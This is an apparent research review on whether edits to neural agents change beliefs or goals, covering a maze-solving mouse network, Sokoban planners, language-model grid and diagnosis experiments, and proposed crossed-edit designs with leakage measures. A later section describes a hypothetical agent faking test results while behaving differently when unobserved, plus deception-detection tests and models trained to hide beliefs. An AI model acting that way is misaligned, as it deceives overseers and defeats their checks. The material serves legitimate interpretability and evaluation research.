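Li and colleagues needed fairly complicated probes only because they labelled the discs black and white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. With these labels, linear probes worked, and adding a vector was enough to change the predicted moves. Someone who searches a network for goals and finds nothing may likewise have chosen the wrong categories.

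### A mouse and a single activation

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that does pursue a goal. The network steers a mouse through mazes, using a picture of the whole maze and no memory of earlier steps. In training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right region. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralization, because the network seems to pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend.

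About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids called channels, each laid out like a coarse map of the maze. In 11 of them, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. They then set one activation in one of these channels to 5.5 and left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

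The researchers also replaced the values in all 11 channels with values from another maze. At the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, this changed the mouse's most likely move in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information. They don't account for all of the cheese's effect on the mouse, because moving the real cheese redirected the mouse more reliably than editing all 11 channels.

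### Goal or belief?

The team first described these results in a blog post with almost the same title, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, where they said they had modified the network's "runtime goals". A reader asked why the edited channel was part of the mouse's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese was. When the cheese moves, the obvious thing to change in the mouse is its belief about the cheese's location.

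One of the researchers replied that changing the mouse's belief about the cheese's location counts as redirecting its motivation. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for a part of the network that attracts the mouse to a location, which depends on where the cheese is, if there is any. Every motivation must be built from simpler parts that are not motivations, so it is unsurprising if one part only registers a location. Another reply was that the channels seem to feed different computations, each of which encourages the mouse to seek cheese in slightly different conditions.

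The reader agreed that motivation must reduce to simple parts, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. A capable agent makes complicated plans, so nobody could reliably predict which false belief would produce a whole class of behaviour, such as petting every cat it meets, but changing its values might produce it. The researcher accepted that redirecting a very advanced AI in this way was impractical, and said the main aim was to learn how training forms motivations.

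Part of this disagreement is about words, since the researcher's definition of motivation includes the belief that guides it. On the definitions used here, the team's own results favour the reader. Their clearest evidence comes from a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it, both recorded with the mouse at its starting square. Subtracting the vector there gives

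$$h_{\text{cheese}} - (h_{\text{cheese}} - h_{\text{none}}) = h_{\text{none}}$$

so the rest of the network receives exactly what it would have received in a maze with no cheese. At that square the edit is equivalent to hiding the cheese, which changes what the mouse has to go on and not what it likes. At other squares the equation holds only roughly. The mouse still usually behaved as if there were no cheese, though in some mazes it didn't.

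Two other results fit the same explanation. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position, whereas a vector for liking cheese should work wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector also had no effect, although a mouse that had come to like cheese more should presumably have sought it more often. A stronger signal wouldn't help a mouse that already detects the cheese. Mini and colleagues also conclude that subtracting the vector probably removes the ability to see cheese at the original position.

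Another vector drew the mouse to the top-right corner, where there was no cheese. This looks more like a goal edit. But the vector came from comparing each maze with a version that had an open path further into the corner, so it may represent a fact about where the mouse can walk.

Mistaken belief may partly explain even the mouse's original failure. A later post, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined one of the policy's channels. In mazes like those used in training, high values in this channel meant that the cheese was almost certainly up, but in other mazes they were less reliable. A mouse that walks past the cheese may therefore be wrong about where the cheese is, even if it wants it as much as ever.

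### Cheese that is sometimes bad

The dispute is hard to settle with this mouse because it uses the cheese's location only to go there. Researchers could train another mouse that uses the location in more than one way. Suppose the mouse gains 10 points for touching the cheese in mazes with a blue border but loses 10 points for touching it in mazes with a red border, where it should avoid the cheese and find the exit. The network also learns to point at the cheese with a second output. After training, the researchers look for cheese-tracking channels again and raise one activation to mark an empty square.

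| | Blue border | Red border | Mouse points at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit changed where the mouse believes the cheese is | goes to the square | avoids the square | the square |
| The edit made the square attractive | goes to the square | goes to the square | the real cheese |

If a mouse went to the square in both mazes and also pointed at it, both its beliefs and its desires would have changed, as they would if the edit had changed a besire (a single state that is both a belief and a desire).

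Watching what the original mouse does when it arrives and finds no cheese would reveal little, though this kind of test worked for the agent that bit into a yellow block. In training, the game ended as soon as the mouse reached the cheese, so the network never learned what to do next. It also can't remember finding no cheese, and the raised activation would keep drawing the mouse back to the same spot.

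The red and blue mazes would only show how the new mouse works. The original mouse never needed to separate the cheese's location from the drive to reach it, so it may use one state for both. It would then resemble Dennett's thermostat, whose reading feeds a single switch.

### Plans in Sokoban

Some game-playing networks contain a third kind of state, a plan. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so some mistakes are permanent. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that a network's activations predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead, and that this plan causally affected what the network did. The plan became longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network also tended to walk in circles at the start, which gave it more time to compute.

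The agent's circular walks make more sense as part of its decision procedure, $D$. An observer who explained every move by beliefs and desires might conclude instead that the agent wanted to walk or hadn't noticed the boxes.

A second study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), worked out how such a network builds its plan. The network stores the plan in channels that each represent a direction. A high value at a square in the "right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square right. The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a transition table. The network uses these weights to extend the plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and puts negative values at obstacles.

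This network learned through a model-free method, so the name of a training method is a poor guide to whether an agent has an editable belief about transitions. In this design the belief might even be easy to edit, because the same weights apply at every square. Changing the weights for rightward pushes should change every plan that includes one, much as overwriting an entry of $T$ does in a model-based agent.

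Raising a value in the "right" channel edits the network's plan without giving it new information about the walls or changing which squares it wants to fill. If the network keeps planning as it plays, it should gradually restore its old plan from the same facts and goals. An edit that the network soon undoes in this way would be an edit to $D$. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes interventions meant to make an agent play better. A successful intervention of this kind is particularly informative, because simply damaging a network is unlikely to improve its play.

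### A key with no door

Language models can also act as agents in these small worlds. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b a grid drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still collected the key in 17 of 100 runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

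The second figure is less dramatic than it sounds. Only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, and a random step on an open grid has up to an even chance of heading towards any given object. Another version had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. A slight bias is enough to decide between equal routes. The researchers also ran the grid without the key, but they don't report what share of those runs took the same route, so some of the 67.3% may reflect a preference for that side of the grid.

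If the key does attract the model, the model may want the key or believe that it needs it. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the instructions conflict with associations from training, such as the link between keys and progress in games. Such an association fits either explanation, because someone who has played many of these games may have learned that keys are usually necessary, or may just have come to like collecting them.

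The prompt could quite plausibly have given the agent a mistaken belief. Although the grid had no door, the prompt included a long explanation of how doors work, an emphatic instruction to pick up the key before opening one, and an example grid with both. If a mistaken belief causes the detours, telling the agent in the prompt that this grid has no doors should stop them.

A better test would start the model with a key. This would be easy, because the prompt already has a line stating whether the model is carrying one. A model that collects keys only because it expects to need one for a door has no reason to fetch a second, whereas a model that values keys does. If the detours continued, they could still be a habit triggered by the letter K, which the researchers could check by deducting points for each key. A model that weighs the value of keys against the penalty should stop collecting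 them once the penalty is large enough.

In the same study, the researchers also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its beliefs. They used probes to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's activations, then worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as a sign that many failures came from a vague picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

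The reconstructed grid may be what the model believed, but then the model's moves should have fitted it better than the real grid. They fitted the real grid better (about 87% against 82.5%), probably because the model had the whole grid in its prompt and used details that the probe missed. The share of mistakes that would have been good moves on the reconstructed grid was highest in fairly open grids, at 88.4%, and lowest in the tightest mazes, at 37.4%. In an open grid several moves are often equally good, so many mistakes will match even a wrong reconstruction by chance.

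### Two parts of a bad move

Okcu and colleagues used the same model in a similar grid. Their belief-action gap is the value the model loses by not making the best move given its own beliefs. This gap is one of two parts of expected regret. The other is the value of information, which is what the model could gain by learning exactly where it stood.

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be at place A or place B, and the numbers below are how much it values the result of each move.

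| | If at A | If at B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 3 |

The agent moves right, although given its beliefs up was better by 1. That difference is the belief-action gap. An agent that knew its position would go up at A and right at B, for an average of 5.5. This is 1.5 more than the 4 it could get without knowing, so the value of information is 1.5. The total regret is 2.5. Better information could remove 1.5 of that, but the other 1 comes from a fault in how the agent chooses.

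To estimate the model's values, Okcu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning, which works out from an agent's behaviour what it finds rewarding. They assumed that the model chooses move $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{g(T(s,a))}}{\sum_{a'} e^{g(T(s,a'))}}$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the state the move leads to and $g$ is its value. They searched for the $g$ that best matched the moves the model had made. They did this once for moves made without any reasoning and once for moves made after it. The results below are averages over 3,194 decisions.

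| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

The decoded beliefs became much less precise. On states the probe hadn't been trained on, its best guess at the model's position was right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% afterward.

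Reasoning probably didn't make the model less sure where it was, since the grid was available to it throughout. The activations just before the answer may instead hold the chosen move in place of the map. Arghal and colleagues found that a probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after it. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model directly about neighbouring walls in 15 states, it always answered correctly, while probes on its activations made mistakes.

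The gap may also have fallen because the fitted values described the moves better after reasoning. They predicted held-out moves barely better than guessing before reasoning and only somewhat better after it. When the values describe the moves poorly, many moves appear to go against them and the gap is large, so a better fit shrinks the gap even if the model has become no better at acting on its beliefs. The belief and value estimates also draw on the same activations, so a change in those activations could shift both at once.

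At points throughout its reasoning, the model favoured one of the best available moves 76.7% of the time. Researchers would therefore probably have predicted its moves better by simply assuming that it wanted to reach the goal square, as the prompt had told it to, than by using the fitted values. They could recalculate the gap using each square's distance from the goal as its value, which would keep $U$ the same before and after reasoning.

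### Changes of mind without changes of belief

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move. Its favoured move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. At each point, they separately asked it six questions about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door. When the favoured move changed, these answers hardly ever went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model switched from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed right.

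This is decent evidence that mistakes about those six facts rarely caused the changes, but other beliefs could have. The model could already see every wall, so it had to work out which route was shortest, and none of the questions asked about that. Someone solving a maze on paper also changes their mind many times without misreading a wall. Such a change could count as a new belief about where a route leads or as a step in the decision procedure, and a question like "How many moves is it to the key if you go left?" would help tell which.

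### Why a sentence worked better than a vector

Steering did no better than a random vector in this experiment. When all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning were replaced with those from a case where the model favoured another move, the model chose that move at most 20.8% of the time.

Editing the text of the reasoning was much more effective. Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence in which the model appeared to double-check the grid and decide that its second choice was correct. When the model had given its first choice a probability below 70%, it switched every time. Even when that probability was at least 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. A similar sentence that named no move changed its choice only 9.6% of the time.

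Arghal and colleagues found a related difference when they copied activations from a grid in which the agent or the goal square was somewhere else. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, but copying them at all layers did if they were copied at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the answer. As with the Othello discs, the rest of the network may undo a narrow edit because the original grid is still in the prompt. The sentence has an advantage because it stays in the text, where every layer can use it.

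It is less clear what the inserted sentence changed. The model may have formed a new belief about the grid, or it may have accepted a conclusion without rechecking it. Asking the model about the neighbouring walls after the insertion would help distinguish these, especially when the inserted move leads into a wall. If the model still reports the wall but walks into it anyway, the sentence has changed its decision but not its belief about the wall.

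## How can an experiment tell which side an edit has changed?

Asking the grid model about its walls after inserting a sentence would check one belief. A fuller test would measure a model's beliefs and preferences, apply an edit aimed at one of them, and see whether a change on that side alone predicts the new behaviour. The most direct test of this kind comes from Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*

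### Diagnosing patients at a stated cost

Four language models (DeepSeek-R1, Llama-4 Scout, GPT-5 set to reason a lot, and GPT-5 set to reason very little) read descriptions of patients. They had to judge whether a patient had structural heart disease, diabetes or a fever, or whether a crying baby had colic. In one conversation, the model gave a probability $p$ that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

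The researchers then looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions. If a false positive (diagnosing a condition that isn't there) costs $c_{FP}$, a false negative (missing one that is) costs $c_{FN}$, and deferring costs $c_D$, the expected costs are

$$\text{diagnose: } (1-p)\,c_{FP} \qquad \text{rule out: } p\,c_{FN} \qquad \text{defer: } c_D$$

They assumed that a model chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{-\text{cost}}$, so it chooses the lowest-cost option most often but sometimes chooses another. For example, if $p$ is 0.3 and the three costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, diagnosing costs 0.7 on average, ruling out costs 1.2 and deferring costs 0.5, so the model most often defers. If deferring cost 1 instead, it would most often diagnose.

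Decisions implied by the fitted costs matched 61 to 82% of each model's actual decisions. When the researchers asked the models what the costs should be, the answers matched only 24 to 60% of those decisions, so asking a model about its values is a poor substitute for observing its decisions.

The researchers then tried to edit the model's goals with prompts that stated the costs it should use, and its beliefs with prompts that gave the true probability for each patient, calculated from medical records or a clinician's statistical model. For each prompt, they predicted how much the total cost of the model's decisions would fall and compared this with the actual fall.

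| The prompt | What changes in the prediction | Correlation with the actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| States costs | costs, to the requested ones | 0.56 |
| States costs | costs, refitted to the new decisions | 0.91 |
| Supplies true probabilities | beliefs only | −0.26 |
| Supplies true probabilities | beliefs, and costs refitted to the new decisions | 0.75 |

Stating costs had roughly the effect expected if the models' beliefs stayed the same. The refitted costs gave better predictions because the models often undershot the requested costs, overshot them or moved in the wrong direction.

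Supplying true probabilities changed more than the models' beliefs. If it had changed only beliefs, the largest improvements would have come in the cases where correcting those beliefs should have helped most, but these cases tended to improve slightly less than the others. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the prompt also changed the models' effective preferences, since they now acted as if deferring were less desirable. Giving a model its own earlier estimate also made it more decisive. That estimate should have given the model no new information, so a change in its beliefs about the patient is an unlikely explanation.

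### How far to trust the correlations

The correlations of 0.91 and 0.75 measure how well the refitted costs describe the same decisions they were fitted to. These correlations could still have been low, because three numbers can't fit just any set of decisions, but a fairer test would refit the costs on half of the patients and predict the decisions for the other half. The correlations of 0.56 and −0.26 don't have this problem, and the contrast between them is the study's best evidence.

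Refitting costs with beliefs held fixed also makes any change in belief appear as a change in cost. Stating costs did change the probabilities that some models reported. The root-mean-square difference between Llama's probabilities with and without stated costs was 0.22, compared with 0.10 between two answers to the same question. For GPT-5, the difference was hardly larger than this ordinary variation. When the researchers refitted the costs using the changed probabilities, they got similar results for every model except Llama.

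A more serious concern is that some models deferred almost every time before receiving either prompt, so their choices reveal very little about the costs they assign to false positives and false negatives. Suppose that a model's probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.8, a false positive costs 1 and deferring costs 0.1. Deferring then always has the lowest expected cost, whether a false negative costs 1 or 10. The fitted costs also predict that the model will keep deferring when it is given the true probabilities, unless these are close to 0 or 1. A poor prediction could therefore come from poorly determined costs instead of a change in preferences.

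The wording of the prompts makes this worse. The model counted as deferring if it answered "No" when asked whether it could make a decision. That question is about its ability, not the cost of deferring, so a model might answer "Yes" simply because it now has a number to go on. Each prompt also ended with a sample answer showing the format. The sample decision was "No" in the original prompt and "Yes" in the prompts that stated costs or supplied probabilities, so some of the models' new decisiveness may have come from copying the sample.

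These problems are simple to fix. The experiment also collected the models' answers about what they would decide if they had to, so researchers could fit the ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs to those answers alone, and could run the original prompt with only the example changed. As it stands, the experiment shows that supplying a probability affected more than the belief it was meant to change, but the further change could have been in $U$ or $D$.

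### Crossing the edits

A better design would use four versions of the same system. One receives a belief edit, one a goal edit, one both, and one a sham edit, which is as large as the others but has no relevant content. With steering, the sham could be a random vector of the same length, though a vector for an unrelated concept would be a stricter control. With synthetic documents, it could be the same number of documents about an unrelated topic. In the diagnosis experiment, it could be an irrelevant number, such as the patient's room number, put where the probability was.

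Sham edits matter because almost any large intervention changes something. They can show that an edit has no special effect, as the random vector did when Okcu and colleagues tried to steer the grid model's moves.

Researchers should adjust the belief edit and the goal edit until they have the same effect on a choice that either edit can change. For the coffee agent, this is the choice between the left room and the tea, since lowering either the probability of coffee to 0.5 or its value to 5 makes the agent switch. They then need one choice that depends only on value and another that depends only on belief.

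An experiment can test what the agent values by offering it a choice between a guaranteed cup of coffee and a guaranteed cup of tea. To test belief, it can offer a choice between two ways of winning a cup of tea. One is a bet that wins if there is coffee in the left room, and the other is a lottery that wins 65% of the time. If tea is worth $t$, the bet is worth $0.8t$ to the original agent, which thinks coffee in the left room is 80% likely, and the lottery is worth $0.65t$. The value of tea cancels out, so the agent should take the bet whenever it thinks coffee in the left room is more than 65% likely.

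| | Left room or tea | Certain coffee or certain tea | Bet on coffee or 65% lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham edit | left room | coffee | bet |
| Belief edit | tea | coffee | lottery |
| Goal edit | tea | tea | bet |
| Both edits | tea | tea | lottery |

The earlier bet on a slice of cake was less useful because a change in the value of cake could have affected the agent's choice. The new bet still assumes that tea is worth the same to the agent whether or not the left room holds coffee, which researchers can't establish from choices alone. It also assumes that the agent believes the lottery's stated odds. By varying those odds, researchers can find where the agent switches, which should be at 80% before the belief edit and 50% after it. They can measure the value of coffee in the same way, by offering guaranteed tea against various chances of coffee.

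A single answer from a language model isn't enough to show which side an edit has changed. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences in the reasoning. If researchers tested belief after one piece of reasoning and value after another, the difference in reasoning could look like an effect of the edit. They should test both after the same reasoning, or average over many runs.

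### Predicting a problem the agent hasn't faced

An edit that passes these tests might have changed only the answers to these questions. Researchers should therefore use the measured belief and value to predict a different kind of choice, such as whether the agent will pay to look into the left room before deciding where to go. If it sees coffee, it can go in, and otherwise it can take the tea.

| | Expected value without looking | Expected value after looking | Most it should pay to look |
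|---|---|---|---|
| Sham edit | 8 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Belief edit | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Goal edit | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both edits | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The belief edit leaves the agent less sure what it will find, so looking becomes more valuable. Looking is worthless after the goal edit because the agent would choose tea whatever it found. At a price of 1.5, only the agent with the belief edit should pay to look.

Smolin and Wilder provide good evidence that measured beliefs can support such predictions in language models. They fitted their account of how belief leads to choice on two of their three subjects and two of their three ways of presenting payoffs. The account still predicted the strongest models' choices accurately when both the subject and the presentation were new.

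Measured preferences have done less well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model won. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for a highly valued outcome only 51.2% of the time (chance is 50%).

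The models could have written better, since a plain instruction to make a strong effort produced the better text in 76.8% of comparisons. This control also shows that the judges could detect a difference. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the measured preferences don't motivate the models. But the incentive to write well depends on a belief as well as a preference. A model that doubts that the sponsor is real, or that extra effort would help it win, has little reason to try harder. The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore the consequences entirely, although training to avoid harmful requests could explain that.

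A goal edit that changed only a model's choices between pairs of outcomes would be a weak result. Researchers should also check whether the edit changes which tasks the model takes on, what it advises, and what it gives up to get the outcome it prefers.

### Applying both edits together

If the two edits are separate, applying both should leave the agent with the probability of 0.5 that the belief edit produced alone and the value of 5 that the goal edit produced alone. The worth of the left room should fall from 8 to 2.5, because the belief edit multiplies it by 0.625 and the goal edit multiplies it by 0.5.

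Testing each edit on its own can miss an interaction between them. For example, the belief edit might lower the probability to 0.5 by itself but to 0.3 once coffee has become less attractive. Researchers should also try each edit in both directions, because only raising the value of coffee changed the beliefs of the agent with wishful thinking.

### Checking skill separately

All these tests assume that the edit hasn't damaged the agent's ability to turn beliefs and values into choices. The simplest check is to state every probability and payoff in the question and see whether the agent still chooses well.

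Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measured this skill in six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. The models read about cases from 20 subjects, such as a student who had failed every course. They first gave a probability based on the evidence alone, for instance that the student would drop out. In a new conversation, they saw the same evidence along with costs, and gave both a probability and a decision. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, it is worth stepping in whenever the probability is above

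$$\frac{100}{100 + 1000} \approx 0.09$$

When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. The costs contained no information about the student, but they also changed the probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 after allowing for random variation.

The researchers then finetuned the models on the decisions that were right given the models' own original probabilities. This was meant to improve $D$ in $D(B, U)$ without changing $B$. The models made fewer contradictory decisions, and the costs now changed their probabilities by only 0.02 to 0.12. Unfamiliar ways of presenting the payoffs made decisions worse but hardly affected the stability of beliefs. On unfamiliar subjects, beliefs were two to three times less stable, while decisions stayed about as good. Keeping a belief steady and acting on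 it therefore seem to be partly separate skills, which is a reason to test both after an edit.

When the payoffs aren't stated, researchers have to estimate skill and preference together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for games in which players can cooperate or act selfishly. A model that acts selfishly may care little about the other player, or it may fail to look beyond the current round. The method fits how much the model values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The method simultaneously fits how heavily the model discounts the future, how often it plans only one step ahead, how consistently it picks the best option, and how often it repeats its last move or acts at random.

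This many adjustable numbers could explain almost any record of play, so the important test is whether they predict play they weren't fitted to. Preferences and habits fitted to a model's play in one game had some predictive value in the others, but preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict play. Ideally, an edit would change the numbers for preference and leave those for skill unchanged.

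### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to measure because beliefs and values have different units. A change of 0.1 in a probability can't be compared directly with a change of 1 in the value of coffee. Crossing the edits solves this because we can compare any change in values with the one the goal edit produces, and any change in beliefs with the one the belief edit produces.

Let $d_B(e)$ be the average size of the change that edit $e$ causes over many belief questions, and $d_U(e)$ the same for value questions. Some of this change is noise or general damage, which the sham edit estimates. What remains on the belief side is

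$$x_B(e) = \sqrt{\max\big(0,\; d_B(e)^2 - d_B(\text{sham})^2\big)}$$

and $x_U(e)$ is defined likewise. Yamin and colleagues used this formula to remove random variation from the small models' changes in belief, with repeated answers to the same question in place of a sham. Squaring is right for noise that is independent of the edit's real effect. It is only approximate for a sham, whose damage may push answers in a consistent direction.

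The two kinds of leakage are then

$$L_{\text{belief edit}} = \frac{x_U(\text{belief edit})}{x_U(\text{goal edit})}, \qquad L_{\text{goal edit}} = \frac{x_B(\text{goal edit})}{x_B(\text{belief edit})}$$

A score of 0 means no detectable leakage. A score of 1 for the belief edit means it changes the model's values as much as the goal edit does. The following example uses invented numbers.

| Invented data | Average change in probabilities | Average change in values |
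|---|---|---|
| Sham edit | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| Belief edit | 0.30 | 1.5 |
| Goal edit | 0.05 | 4.1 |

After removing the sham's effect, the belief edit changes values by $\sqrt{1.5^2 - 0.9^2} = 1.2$ and the goal edit changes them by $\sqrt{4.1^2 - 0.9^2} = 4$, so the belief edit's leakage is 1.2/4, or 30%. The goal edit changes probabilities by 0.04 and the belief edit changes them by about 0.30, so the goal edit's leakage is about 13%. Without the sham, the belief edit's leakage would have appeared to be 37%. Most of that would have been real, but any edit of that size would have caused the rest.

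The score on the value questions must not include changes in instrumental goals that a new belief justifies. Researchers can avoid most such changes by asking about things the agent seems to want for their own sake. For the remaining questions, they can subtract the change that $D(B', U)$ predicts. They should also report the result for each question, because an edit that greatly changes one important value and leaves 99 others alone would have a low average change.

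The measure also depends on how strong the two edits are. A very strong goal edit would make the belief edit's leakage look small, so the experimenter should first adjust the edits to have the same effect on an ambiguous choice.

### When the model has a reason to mislead

A model could know what researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Suppose the coffee agent realises they want to remove its taste for coffee and will keep editing it until they succeed. It might choose tea in every test, producing the same results as a successful goal edit, but still take the coffee when it thinks nobody is watching.

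*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to catch some misleading reports of belief. If a reported probability contains everything the model knows about whether a patient is ill, the model's decision shouldn't help anyone who has seen the report predict the illness. For example, a model might report a 50% chance of illness for each of 100 patients but diagnose 50 as ill and 50 as healthy. If 40 of the first group turn out to be ill and only 10 of the second, the model knew more than it reported.

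Researchers can use this test without knowing the model's preferences, as long as those preferences depend only on its decision and whether the patient is ill. If they could also depend on the patient's description, they could explain any decision. A second test is whether the model moves towards decisions that suit ill patients as its reported probability rises. Yamin and colleagues used the same four models and diagnosis tasks as in the experiment with costs. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained information missing from the reported probabilities. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the illness by an average of 15% for Llama and 5 or 6% for the others.

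This needn't mean that any model was hiding something. The reports and decisions came from separate conversations, and if a report varies randomly around what the model believes, a second answer from the same model will supply some of the missing information. Passing both tests wouldn't prove honesty either. The researchers prove that a model passes if and only if its reports and decisions could have come from a roughly rational agent that believes the reports, and a sufficiently capable model could imitate such an agent.

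Follow-up questions may not help either. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that they work for ordinary beliefs but could fail for models that are keeping up a lie. It is better to choose beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says. For example, researchers have trained models to believe that the user is a man or a woman and to hide that belief, which still influences their other answers.

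The same approach could help with goals. Researchers could mix the important choices into ordinary work, where it isn't obvious which answer they want, and offer the model things it seems to value and would have to forgo if it were faking. But a patient agent might give up a great deal of coffee now to keep its taste for coffee, so behaviour alone can't rule out faking.

Probes offer a check that doesn't depend on the model's honesty, but a probe may detect information that the model never uses. A probe's reading is better evidence of a belief if changing the activations along the probe's direction moves the switching point in the 65% lottery but doesn't change the choice between certain coffee and certain tea. A change along a value probe's direction should do the reverse. If neither change affects any choice, agreement between a probe and the model's report shows only that the information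 is present.

### Working out beliefs and goals together

Even without deception, researchers have to infer both beliefs and goals from the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes a triad of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing any two often allows a good guess at the third. Animals are easier to study because we know roughly what they want, such as food, safety and mates, whereas with a language model we often know only the actions.

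In one of the paper's examples, the researchers told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept answering as Qwen in normal conversation, although strong evidence could persuade it otherwise. It was hard to tell whether Gemini believed the prompt or wanted to follow an instruction to play Qwen. To find out, the researchers told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, and it no longer kept to the role in the same way. They took this as a sign that the original prompt had changed its belief, because a model that only wanted to obey should have kept up the pretence too.

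The crossed design risks similar circular reasoning. Researchers would call something a belief edit because it changes the results of the belief tests, and they would trust those tests because belief edits change their results. They can avoid this by starting with interventions where there is little dispute about which side changes. For the coffee agent, opening the door to the left room and letting it look should change only its beliefs about what is inside. Letting it drink coffee until it has had enough should mainly change how much it wants another cup, as with the rats that ate their fill. If the belief tests respond to the first intervention and the value tests to the second, researchers can use them on edits they understand less well.

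Language models don't get tired of coffee, but researchers can supply a goal by stating payoffs. They can then measure the model's beliefs from its bets, and use those beliefs to work out what it wants in tasks without stated payoffs. This assumes that the model uses the same beliefs in both. In the small models, merely adding costs changed the reported probabilities by around 0.2, which is enough to spoil the method. Stronger models may be more stable, but researchers should check before relying on it. (They can do so by asking for the same probability with several different sets of payoffs.)

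### A result that would count against any clean split

A leaky edit doesn't show that the network mixes beliefs with goals, because the edit may just be crude. In the invented data, suppose that the belief edit lowers probabilities by 0.30 and values by 1.2, and that the goal edit lowers them by 0.04 and 4. If the effects add up, researchers can combine the full belief edit with 30% of the goal edit in reverse:

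$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.30 \\ -1.2 \end{pmatrix} - 0.3 \begin{pmatrix} -0.04 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.29 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top number is the change in probabilities, and the bottom number is the change in values. The combination lowers probabilities and leaves values unchanged, although each of its parts alone changes both. Steering vectors are easy to scale and reverse in this way, while finetuning is harder to reverse. An average of zero could also result from changes in opposite directions that cancel out, so the combination would also have to pass when each question is checked separately.

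This trick fails if every edit changes the two sides in the same proportion. Suppose one edit lowers probabilities by 0.30 and values by 1.2, another lowers them by 0.10 and 0.4, and a third raises them by 0.20 and 0.8. Any combination of these edits will also change values by 4 for every change of 1 in probability. Finding this pattern with prompts, steering and finetuning alike would be strong evidence against a clean split, provided that the new beliefs gave the agent no reason to change its values and that the sham edits didn't show the same pattern. If a sham edit did show it, that would suggest that the answers to both sets of questions depended on something else, such as a tendency to agree.

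If, before any edit, the agent switches from the bet to the lottery at 80% when the prize is tea but at 50% when the prize is money, no single probability describes what it believes about the left room, which would undermine the measurements. Money might simply matter more to it when there is no coffee, and researchers would have to rule that out with actions that change the chance of coffee. If its belief still varied with the prize, $B$ would depend on $U$. Yamin and colleagues tried a mild version of this test by telling models how the accuracy of a reported probability would be scored. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did between repeats of the same question, but Llama's changed considerably more.

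Neither result would prove that separation is impossible, since some untried edit might achieve it. But if a model passed the skill checks, and many kinds of edit always changed its beliefs and values in the same proportion, the simplest explanation would be that it used one state for both.
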